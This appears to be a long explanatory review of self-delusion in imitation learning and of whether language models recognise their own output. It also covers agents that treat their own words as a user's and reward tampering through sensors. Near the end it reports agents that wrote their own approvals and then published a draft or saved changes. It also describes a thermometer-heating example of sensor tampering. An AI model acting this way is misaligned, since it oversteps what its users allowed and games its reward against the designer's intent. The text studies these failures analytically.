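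### How a wrong guess grows stronger

Finding the frog reveals the mistake immediately in the two-box task, but in a noisier task the mistake can persist through repeated failures. Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best but chooses it only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

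If the model counts its own choices as evidence, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one other machine, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A win multiplies those odds by a further 3, and a loss divides them by 3. The table shows the combined effect of one play.

| Result of the play | Odds if the choice counts as evidence | Odds if only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
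| Win | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| Loss | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

A loss thus makes the model more confident in the machine that lost. After one losing play, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33, when it should fall to about 0.08. A bad machine wins about once in four plays, and four plays with one win multiply the odds that it is the best by 2 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 144. If the model counted only the results, those odds would fall to a ninth of their starting value.

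In one 20-round run, the model treated its choices as evidence and played machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was the best. It won only five times. In a second run of this kind it also settled on a wrong machine, and in a third it found the right one. In each of three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it played machine 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Six runs are only an illustration, but their results fit the odds.

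The corrected agent chooses each action by drawing one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for balancing exploration against reward. Under broad conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

### When the error cannot arise

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if no hidden confounder links the action to what follows. If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning on its own choice doesn't change its belief about the location. If the expert was guessing too, P(a | θ) is the same for every θ and cancels out. The error from conditioning is likely to be small if the observations reveal almost everything the expert knew.

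Otherwise, the agent needs to know the causal structure, which the recordings may not show. Suppose a host waits until someone opens a box and then slips the prize into it. The recordings would look the same as if the prize's location had guided the choice, with a prize in every chosen box. But now the model's own choice would determine where the prize was, so conditioning on that choice would give the right answer, and a chance of 1/2 would be wrong.

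The open window that disturbed the heater's circuits was the same kind of confounder, but in that case the agent misjudged its heater's effect. A self-deluded agent would instead conclude from its own use of the heater that the window was open.

The same structure occurs in text. People who name the author of a research paper have usually looked it up, so a language model learns to treat such a statement as good evidence of who wrote the paper. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model that has no information about a paper's author guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this guess, and may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

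To avoid this, the model must treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as ordinary evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the failure with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has twice corrected the order to tacos. The example shows what the theory predicts, but a real model could repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as paying too little attention to the correction.

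### Asking what the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model that treats its past actions correctly without calculating the interventions. They call it counterfactual teaching. The expert knows the hidden fact, the model doesn't, and each round goes as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to every action the expert might take.
2. It draws one action from those probabilities and carries it out.
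3. The expert names the action that they would have taken at this point.
4. Training adjusts the model to give the expert's action a higher probability. It does not penalise the model for the action it took.
5. The world responds to the model's action, and training adjusts the model to predict that response. This last step is "factual teaching".

In the two-box game, a model trained on recordings sees a prize after every choice and learns to predict one with certainty. A model that opens the boxes itself during training finds the prize half the time, so it learns to predict a chance of 1/2. It learns how to choose from the expert's answers, but those answers are not part of the history it uses to make later predictions. Ortega and colleagues prove that, if the network is flexible enough and training succeeds, the model's predictions match those of an agent that treats past actions as interventions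 and past observations as evidence.

The method needs an expert who will answer questions while the model acts, and recordings cannot replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1, but the model opens box 2. The recording does not show what the model would have found. The trainer could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was probably in a different place from where it was in the first recording. More recordings don't help, because the expert's choice depends on the hidden fact in every one. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and suggested that a solution would need assumptions about what the expert might have known.

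### Further training on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that self-delusion disappears, even without an expert, when a model trains again on its own actions and their real outcomes. As in step 5 of counterfactual teaching, the model's choices are independent of the hidden fact, so its new data contain the correct probabilities. After playing a thousand games with the boxes itself, it would have seen about 500 frogs.

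An agent needs to observe the outcomes of its actions to learn from them. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a language model's output to a collection of text and training the model on that text again will only confirm its delusions. Even a thousand sentences naming Maxwell as the author would contain no outcomes for the model to learn from.

A model's predictions also depend on the mix of games in its training data. If half the games come from the expert and half from the model, the prize follows 75 percent of all choices. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of game apart will predict a 75 percent chance of the prize, which is wrong for both. It needs some sign of who is acting to predict both correctly. Language models may have such a sign, since *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained beyond the initial prediction stage respond differently to text they wrote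 themselves.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed. The expert players knew the whole code. A small network trained on their games could learn the ten fixed positions but could only guess the rest. It also learned that the lock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches. In a simpler version with three unknown switches, a player who flips them one after another has tried only four of the eight possible settings, yet the network predicted success with near certainty.

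The researchers measured the gap between the network's predicted chance of success and the true one, on a scale where 0 means no gap. Retraining the network on its own games reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. The network had learned to predict when it would fail, as it should once a delusion is removed, but its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A network trained only on random play found the code in 0.05 percent of games, so the expert recordings were still valuable.

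*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* also describes a related error about the agent's own future. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its designer has it imitate the ones who won. A quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win, and half of those who start with a heart do. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model does the same two thirds of the time. It would have followed a first diamond with two more and won, but it chooses its first card as if it would play the later rounds at random, like the players it learned from.

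Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own winning games leads to optimal play. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

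Companies already train language models on the models' own output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a model produces answers and learns from people's ratings of them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that learning from its own output is one reason a model becomes more capable with such training. They experimented only with small networks and games and left full-scale language models to future work. The theory also suggests that ratings can correct a delusion only if they depend on the hidden fact. If the person rating an answer doesn't know who wrote the paper either, "Maxwell" may score as well as the right name.

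### The brake light

Imitation can also fail when the imitator has all the information the expert had. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

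A useless rule can agree with an expert almost all the time. Suppose an expert brakes for a pedestrian during ten consecutive steps out of every hundred, and a light shows whether the brake was on at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first braking step, when the light is still off, and at the first step after braking, when it is still on. It agrees with the expert on the other 98. But when the rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes and the light never comes on. If something else pressed the brake once, the light would come on and the rule would never release the brake.

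De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several simulated tasks by adding the player's previous action to the model's input. In the video game Pong, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The extra information made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings, but worse at playing. They point to the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' study of driving in a realistic video game. A model given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it. But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although collision counts varied widely.

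A car's speed can mislead a model in the same way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained models on recordings from a driving simulator. A car stopped at a red light is usually still stopped a moment later, so the models learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. In test drives, some cars stopped and never started again. The share of drives that failed for this reason rose as the researchers added training data.

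### Two different causes

In the two-box game, the model draws a false conclusion about the world from its own action. The driving model is wrong about why the expert braked, because it mistakes an effect of the last action for a reason for the next one, but it need not have any false belief about the road. The expert didn't need any information that the model lacked. De Haan and colleagues identify the confounder as the previous situation and action, which both turn on the light and make further braking likely.

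A model that predicted the expert perfectly in every situation it encountered would notice the pedestrian at the first braking step, so the brake-light failure would disappear. But a model that perfectly predicted the expert with the boxes would still be deluded. Ortega and colleagues draw the same distinction for DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner encounters. The labels become less useful as an ordinary learner's predictions approach perfection, but when a relevant fact is hidden from the learner, they remain necessary however much data it has.

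*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes both errors in the same way, by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder. This fits cases where the camera misses the hazard, but not cases where the pedestrian is visible, because the model then receives the information and fails to use it.

Both problems can occur together. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert could sense which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. In the recordings, the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changed, learners that relied on the compass steered into walls.

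### Remedies and how far they work

De Haan and colleagues' solution is to find out which inputs the expert uses. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the task and keep those that earn the most reward. In the brake light example, a few drives would show that ignoring the light works better. In two simple control tasks, the method found the right inputs within tens of attempts, and in Pong it did as well as a comparable model that had never seen the extra number. The method requires inputs that separate into meaningful parts. Asking the expert about selected situations also worked in the control tasks but not in the video games.

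Tagor and colleagues instead use a diagram of what causes what to calculate which inputs are safe, and this rules out the compass. Their two new methods reached about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost always failed. This supports Ortega and colleagues' claim that the recordings lack the causal structure. But someone has to supply a correct diagram, which the researchers know in a simulator because they built the simulated world.

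Other remedies leave the misleading input in place and try to make the model rely on it less. Codevilla and colleagues trained their driving network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues for when to go or stop. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other approaches for cars, including hiding the car's past motion at random during training and letting the model practise in a simulator that responds to its actions.

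A robot that has to remember what it has done needs some of its history. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, had a two-armed robot put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. When the robot's controller received past camera images, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a recording. Across four such tasks, adding the past images lowered the average success rate from 14.4 to 12.8 percent. Showing the controller only a few key moments, chosen by a separate vision-language model, raised the rate to 53.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for the best earlier method.

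Sobol Mark and colleagues trace the problem to the recordings, which contain only a small part of the histories a robot's mistakes can produce. In a simulated task where the robot enters a password, they trained the network to keep count of the buttons it had pressed, which was the information it needed. The count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but the success rate fell from 55.5 to 19 percent. In a task with mugs, adding demonstrations made the ordinary controller worse at first, but with enough of them it caught up with the new method. More data can therefore help if it covers the situations the robot gets into, whereas Codevilla and colleagues' extra hours mostly repeated the same few kinds of driving.

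Recent driving systems still depend heavily on their own speed. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the speed input of a standard planning model with zero, and the average error in its planned path rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. The error of their own model, which adjusts for typical driving contexts, rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. Their model did better in both conditions, but both models' errors grew about ninefold. The test overstates how much the models mistake their own actions for evidence about the world, because any good planner needs the car's speed to work out where it will be in three seconds and would do worse with a false reading.

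Letting a planner control the car is a better test, because its mistakes then affect what it sees next. In a simulator that does this, Tang and colleagues' model completed 19.4 percent of its drives, compared with 14.2 percent for the standard one. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), from November, still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge, and notes that models can score competitively on driving tests using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't show that a planner brakes because of the pedestrian.

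## Whether language models recognise their own output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it reads all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model's own words therefore reach it through the same input as the user's words, a web page or another model's answer.

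The software around a language model labels each stretch of text as the user's or the model's. But these labels are also part of the text, and they can be wrong. For example, a developer can write the start of an answer and label it as the model's, which is known as a prefill. A model that mistakes a prefill for its own words may defend a view that someone else gave it. If it instead fails to recognise words it did write, it risks self-delusion, because it may treat its own earlier guess as evidence.

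Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a language model no reason to learn to recognise its own output. The model predicts text that already exists, and its predictions never affect what comes next. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Its words then become part of what it reads, so it could benefit from recognising them.

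### Lower uncertainty on its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey looked for signs of recognition in how uncertain models are about the next token. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible token and the sum covers all of them. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06.

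Across several families of post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on the models' own text than on text from elsewhere. Some of this difference could come from the kind of text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, which differ from chat answers in many ways besides authorship.

The researchers therefore had five models answer the same 20 prompts, and then gave every model all the answers to read as if it had written them. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's answers had just been easier to predict, the other four models would also have had their lowest entropy on them. The base version of Llama, which had only been through pretraining, had nearly the same entropy on Llama's answers as on the other models' answers.

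The effect also grew with each size class, from almost nothing in models with about 2 billion parameters to a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. To see when the effect appears in training, G. and Lindsey compared four versions of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage.

| Latest training stage | Entropy on its own text, labelled as the model's answer | Entropy on its own text, labelled as the user's or unlabelled |
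|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| Imitating example answers | Lower | Higher |
| Learning which of two answers people prefer | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The two middle stages used existing answers, so OLMo-3 began to respond differently to its own text before it had trained on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes a model more confident when it answers. More of its tokens then turn out as expected, which lowers its uncertainty about later tokens. They say they don't have a full explanation.

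### A signal of surprise

The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30. When the model samples from these probabilities, the average surprise is 0.33, which equals the entropy. If a different writer used each word half the time, the average would be 1.20. Over a long passage, someone else's text therefore tends to have a higher average surprise than the model's own.

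To measure how surprise affects uncertainty, the researchers added a single token to a fixed text, choosing anything from the likeliest continuation to a much less likely one. If H is the entropy before the added token and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly fitted

(H′ − H) / H = a × (S − H) / H + β.

The sensitivity, a, was similar in all conditions. The constant, β, was near zero on web pages but strongly negative when the post-trained model was about to answer in a chat. Suppose the entropy H is 1, the token's surprisal S is 2, and a is 0.2. The entropy then rises by 20 percent if β is zero, but falls by 10 percent if β is −0.3. Because β is negative in a chat, uncertainty drops even after a token that is exactly as surprising as the model should expect.

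G. and Lindsey found patterns of activity inside the network that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activity towards the high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it towards low surprise lowered that entropy. The surprise signal therefore causes at least part of the effect, though the intermediate steps remain unknown.

Low surprise is an unreliable sign of authorship, because a model also predicts memorised passages with great confidence, whoever wrote them. Still, surprise alone may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers replaced the assistant's side of a conversation with another model's text and kept the format the same, Llama represented surprise and entropy in almost unrelated patterns of activity. The other model was much smaller, so some of the difference may reflect the quality of the writing.

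### An inserted word and a planted concept

A model may also be able to say whether it wrote something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave the models a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as their answer. When he then asked whether they had meant to say that word, they usually replied that it was an accident.

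This reply is correct, but a model could give it by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether the model's earlier activity also mattered, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to that activity while the model read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. He got this pattern by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words.

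Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often when the matching concept had been planted. In some replies it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason for it. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also planted the concept of an unrelated word to check that the effect depended on the match. Planting the matching concept after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. Among the nine released models tested, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

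People make a similar mistake. In Wegner and Wheatley's pointer experiment, when someone else forced the pointer to stop on an object, students took more credit for the stop if they had heard the object's name shortly before. In both experiments, a thought that matched the result and came at the right time led to a claim of authorship.

Lindsey describes the earlier activity as the model's intention. The experiment shows that the answer depends on what happened in the network before the word appeared. But a planted pattern may represent more than one thing, and it could mark bread as relevant to the sentence without creating anything like an intention to say it. Lindsey also stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a separate test, when Opus 4.1 was asked directly about planted concepts, it detected and named them only about 20 percent of the time.

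### Reports that bypass the surprise signal

G. and Lindsey examined the network further to see how Llama detects a prefill. They used open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model tended to settle on a topic before its first word, so 50 answers to the same request covered fewer topics than the base model's did. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open-ended request.

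They then had Llama answer and report whether someone had prefilled the opening. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and can use them later. The researchers replaced the results stored for the open request with those for the request about haggis, so that the prefill matched the stored request. With the prefill alone, Llama had given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. After the replacement, this fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the other. The same replacement could also make Llama report a prefill that had never happened, when it had chosen its own food but the stored results were for haggis. This worked in all eight topics tested, though not at every moment when the researchers tried it.

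The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the comparison with the stored request must happen when the model has to report, rather than as each word arrives. The researchers also split the replacement's effect into a part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy and a part that did not. The first part did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect.

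A model may thus become less certain after a prefill but not report it, or it may report a prefill without using its surprise. The evidence for separate mechanisms comes from one model and a few simple prompts, so other models may work differently.

### How far the comparison with corollary discharge goes

Claude's answer about "bread" resembles the use of a corollary discharge, since both involve checking an output against earlier internal activity. But a corollary discharge comes from a command the animal has issued. A language model's network produces only probabilities, and a program outside the network draws the token, so the network has no copy of the choice until it reads that token.

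Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, and the sampling program draws "coffee". If someone then changes the word to "tea", comparing it with the network's earlier activity could not reveal the change, because "tea" fits that activity better than "coffee" does. Edits would be undetectable if the editor drew every word from the model's own probabilities.

The timing also differs. In the electric fish, the signal reaches the sensory areas around the time of every pulse, whereas Llama's comparison seems to run only when a question requires it.

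A language model also has much less need for a forward model than an animal does. An animal has to predict how a movement will change what it senses, whereas a token returns to the language model exactly as the program wrote it. Subtracting its own words wouldn't help the model either, because it has to read them to continue the sentence. The surprise signal compares a prediction with an input, but the model predicts everyone's words, so a predictable remark by the user also produces little surprise. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues' objection to the comparator model applies here, since a match between prediction and observation doesn't establish who produced the observation.

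### Recognising a style

Most tests of self-recognition show a model its text outside the conversation where it wrote it, so the model can't consult its activity from when it was writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several of these tests. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could pick out their own summaries, and Laine and colleagues found that some larger models could pick out their own continuations of a text. Ackerman and colleagues later found a direction in the activity of a small Llama model that could be used to make it claim or deny having written almost any text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which includes a self-recognition test of this kind, describes the ability as "amnesic authorship attribution", based on statistical regularities instead of memory.

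*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) shows how closely a model's judgements about authorship can follow style. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read one-sentence summaries and answered whether it had written them. It gave the answer "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost zero for those written by people. It also denied writing well-known passages such as Shakespeare's, although its entropy on them is very low, so its answer cannot depend on low entropy alone.

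But it was about as confident that it had written its base version's summaries. When G. told the network to write summaries as a pirate, the ordinary assistant gave "me" a probability of only 0.05 for them, compared with 0.89 for summaries the same network had written as a librarian. It recognised the assistant's way of writing, which is useful evidence of authorship only as long as the network writes like the assistant and nobody else does.

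In other tests, models are much worse at recognising their own output. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a text. With ten possible authors, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time, and most of the models scored lower. When the models had to name the author, they did about as well as they would have by guessing.

Prefills in a conversation give a model more evidence about whether it wrote the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether the text was its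 own, it detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning.

When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models were much more likely to identify it as foreign, but the rewording had little consistent effect on their choices. When the insertion contradicted a model's preference, the model was far more likely to return to its usual choice, often while still identifying the text as its own. A return to the usual choice is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the text as foreign.

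In longer records of agents at work, the models relied on cues that had little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a successful programming run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini claimed the run as its own, writing "I remember the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 labelled almost every run as not its own, including most of the successful runs it had produced. Opus 4.5 correctly labelled one message as not its own because the testing software had left hidden tags in it. Neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.2 could recognise its own output in every setting. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80 percent on programming runs and 52 percent on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41 and 74 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

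A sharper test is whether a model detects changes to its own text better than changes to someone else's. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four open models. Even when warned of possible changes, the models usually did only slightly better than chance at detecting them, and they often missed the removal of the whole second half of the reasoning. They did about equally well when another model had written the original reasoning. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time on one set of questions, but they almost never found a reworded or missing step. These results suggest that the models were looking for oddities in the argument, which any careful reader could do.

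### Questions that invite a particular answer

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question partly reflects which answer it favours. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) cites evidence that models tend to say "yes" when asked whether they have detected tampering. The bias can also go the other way, since most of the models in *Know Thyself?* rarely said they had written anything.

A model that answers "not me" 90 percent of the time, whoever wrote the text, would detect 90 percent of prefills but also reject 90 percent of its own text. Wang and colleagues therefore average the share of correct answers on the model's own text with the share on other text. For this model, the average is (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Opus 4.5 said that 88 percent of inserted histories showing an agent misbehaving were not its own, but Wang and colleagues had no such comparison for this result.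 They could not easily get the model to misbehave in this way itself, so it is unknown how often it would wrongly reject such histories when they were its own.

For the test that asked about planted concepts, Lindsey checked whether planting a concept made the models more likely to say "yes" to any question. He planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models did not say "yes" more often. In the experiment with "bread", planting the concept of an unrelated word serves a similar purpose. If planting any concept made the models more likely to accept the inserted word, the unrelated concept should have done so too.

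### Changes that nobody mentions

Cetoli's benchmark, published in August 2026, avoids the problem because it includes no questions about tampering. It measures what models do when a program changes their answers as they write. Nineteen open models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions. Every time a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with something else, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Each question was repeated with 101 replacements, made up of 100 random words and the phrase "Mandela effect" (a name for shared false memories), giving 10,100 trials per model. Three of the 19 models also classified all the replies by majority vote.

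| Reaction in the reply | Lowest and highest rate among the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Becomes incoherent, repetitive or fixed on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gives the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarks that a word is out of place | 1–46% |
| States that a word was replaced | 0–1.3% |

A reply could count in more than one row. Across all models, fewer than 0.1 percent of replies stated that a word had been replaced. Some replies gave a false explanation instead. After the program inserted "rowboat", one model apologised and wrote that it had meant to say something else. Another model treated "doormat" as a typo in the user's question.

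In all 19 models, the average surprise over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A large rise did not mean that a model would comment on the odd word. The model with the largest rise did so in only 13 percent of its replies, while the model that commented most often, in 46 percent, had a rise of just 0.18 nats.

The rise in surprise is not evidence of self-recognition, because a garbled sentence is hard to continue whoever garbled it. The lack of correct explanations is also weaker evidence against self-recognition than it seems. Nothing in the conversation suggested that anyone could alter the answer, so a typo was a reasonable guess, and the program kept replacing words while the models tried to comment. The result does show that these models seldom volunteer the right explanation. In other tests, Napa and colleagues found that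 detection fell to chance when the models were not warned. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned unprompted that the text was not theirs.

### Training models to report their internal states

A model that could report the probability it had given to a word would have better evidence than style for whether it wrote the word. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to give such reports. Proprioception is the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving, and Geiping uses the word for reports on a network's internal states that someone with access to the network can check.

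Many of the questions concern the network's "experts". In some language models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A question might ask which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer is in the network's computation, not in the text. One of the models tested has 256 experts in a layer, so a guess would be right one time in 256.

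Geiping used 12 types of question, including ones about the probability of the next token and the entropy at a given point. Training changes the network and therefore the correct answers, so Geiping had to take them from the network's current state at every step. Answers the model could have guessed from the word alone counted for less. The models first learned from fixed question-and-answer templates, then from conversations they generated themselves.

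The main 8-billion-parameter model learned many of the tasks. It identified experts and alternative next tokens well, but did not learn to report the share of the router's weight that went to the top expert. The skill carried over to conversations of other lengths and to questions about its earlier reports. In other model families, accuracy on the model's own previous answers varied widely.

One test suggests a limit to what these models can detect about their own processing. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how many conversations the computer handles at once, sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts ranks first. In these cases, the model named one of the two but was right no more often than chance. It may have been inferring the likely result from other information in the network, without access to the actual decision.

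Geiping did not test whether the training helps a model recognise its own text. A report that the model had given "bread" a probability of one in a million would be good evidence that someone had inserted the word. Such a report would not help with "tea" and "coffee", where the inserted word was the likelier one.

### Agents that answer themselves

The opposite mistake, in which an agent takes its own words for someone else's, has occurred in everyday use. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) reports asking Anthropic's programming agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five typos, wrote a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "no that was your message!" On another occasion it asked whether to repeat a search for flights, then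 answered as if it were the user.

Edward James Young reports similar behaviour in an online forum from two versions of Claude that were monitoring training runs. The agent would write a message under the label for a human speaker and then follow it, sometimes changing how it monitored the run. Another user posted an exchange there in which the agent asked whether to save its changes and then approved them itself. When the user objected that they had not typed the approval, the agent agreed that the message had not come from them but did not say that it had written the message itself.

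The cause of these errors is unclear. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, first suspected that the surrounding software had labelled the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation neared the maximum length, which makes a fault in the model more plausible. Forum commenters suggested that the model had failed to track the markers that separate the speakers. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

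Whichever the cause, a wrong label could make the agent treat its own suggestion as an instruction. The style of the text did not prevent this, and the agent may have had little other evidence of who wrote it. Young also points out that many systems delete a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, so the agent can read what it wrote but not the reasoning that led to it. Ye's small network needed a trace of its past actions before a classifier could reliably read much about them. Developers can give an agent a similar record by having the software log which program or person wrote each message and changed each file. The log matters even more for files, because a changed line usually has no label showing who wrote it.

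## Changes an agent makes to its own sensors and reward signal

An agent can tamper with its own sensor while knowing exactly what it caused. An agent that holds a lamp to its thermometer can know that it made the reading rise, and by how much, unlike an agent that approves its own suggestion because it thinks someone else wrote it. If the first agent's reward depends on the reading, knowing the lamp's effect helps it choose to use the lamp.

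### Three rewards for the same room

At each step the sun adds 1 degree to the reading, the heater 2 and the lamp 4, but the lamp warms only the thermometer. The designer wants a warm room and has an agent that correctly works out which changes it caused. There are at least three ways to turn that ability into a reward:

| Action | Every change in the reading | Self-caused changes removed | Only self-caused changes that pass through the room's temperature |
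|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heater | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If every change counts, the lamp wins, and subtracting the do-nothing baseline would not change the order.

The designer could instead exclude every change the agent caused from its reward, so that it gains nothing from readings it produced itself. The agent then gets no extra reward for using the lamp, but it also gets none for using the heater, so it has no reason to do its job. An electric fish looking for prey can discard the effects of its own pulse, but a heating agent's job is to change the temperature.

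Counting only the self-caused changes that pass through the room's temperature gives the right answer, but it requires more knowledge than predicting the readings does. A forward model of the readings needs only the sum of the room's temperature, r, and the thermometer's extra warmth, b. Suppose one agent's model has the lamp adding 4 degrees to b, and another's has it adding 4 degrees to r. Both agents predict a reading of 23 and correctly conclude that they caused 4 degrees of the rise. But the reward for using the lamp is 0 under the first model and 4 under the second, which is more than the reward for using the heater. The agent therefore needs a correct model of its sensor as well as of itself.

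Watching the reading for longer doesn't show whether the lamp warmed the room. When the agent takes the lamp away, the reading drops by 4 degrees at once, whereas the heater's warmth stays. Someone who knows that air cools slowly would conclude that the lamp never warmed the room, but the readings alone fit equally well with a lamp that warms the room only while it is there.

This argument rests on an invented example. It shows what information such a reward requires, but not how often real agents would reach for the lamp.

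### A sensor with a setting that the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the problem. They write the observation as

O = O(S; θ),

where S stands for the features of the world that matter to the task and θ for the relation between those features and the observation. In the room, S is r, θ is b, and the function adds them. The designer expects θ to vary a little. A cheap thermometer might be half a degree out in either direction. The agent tampers with its sensor if it moves θ outside the intended range, as the lamp does by setting b to 4.

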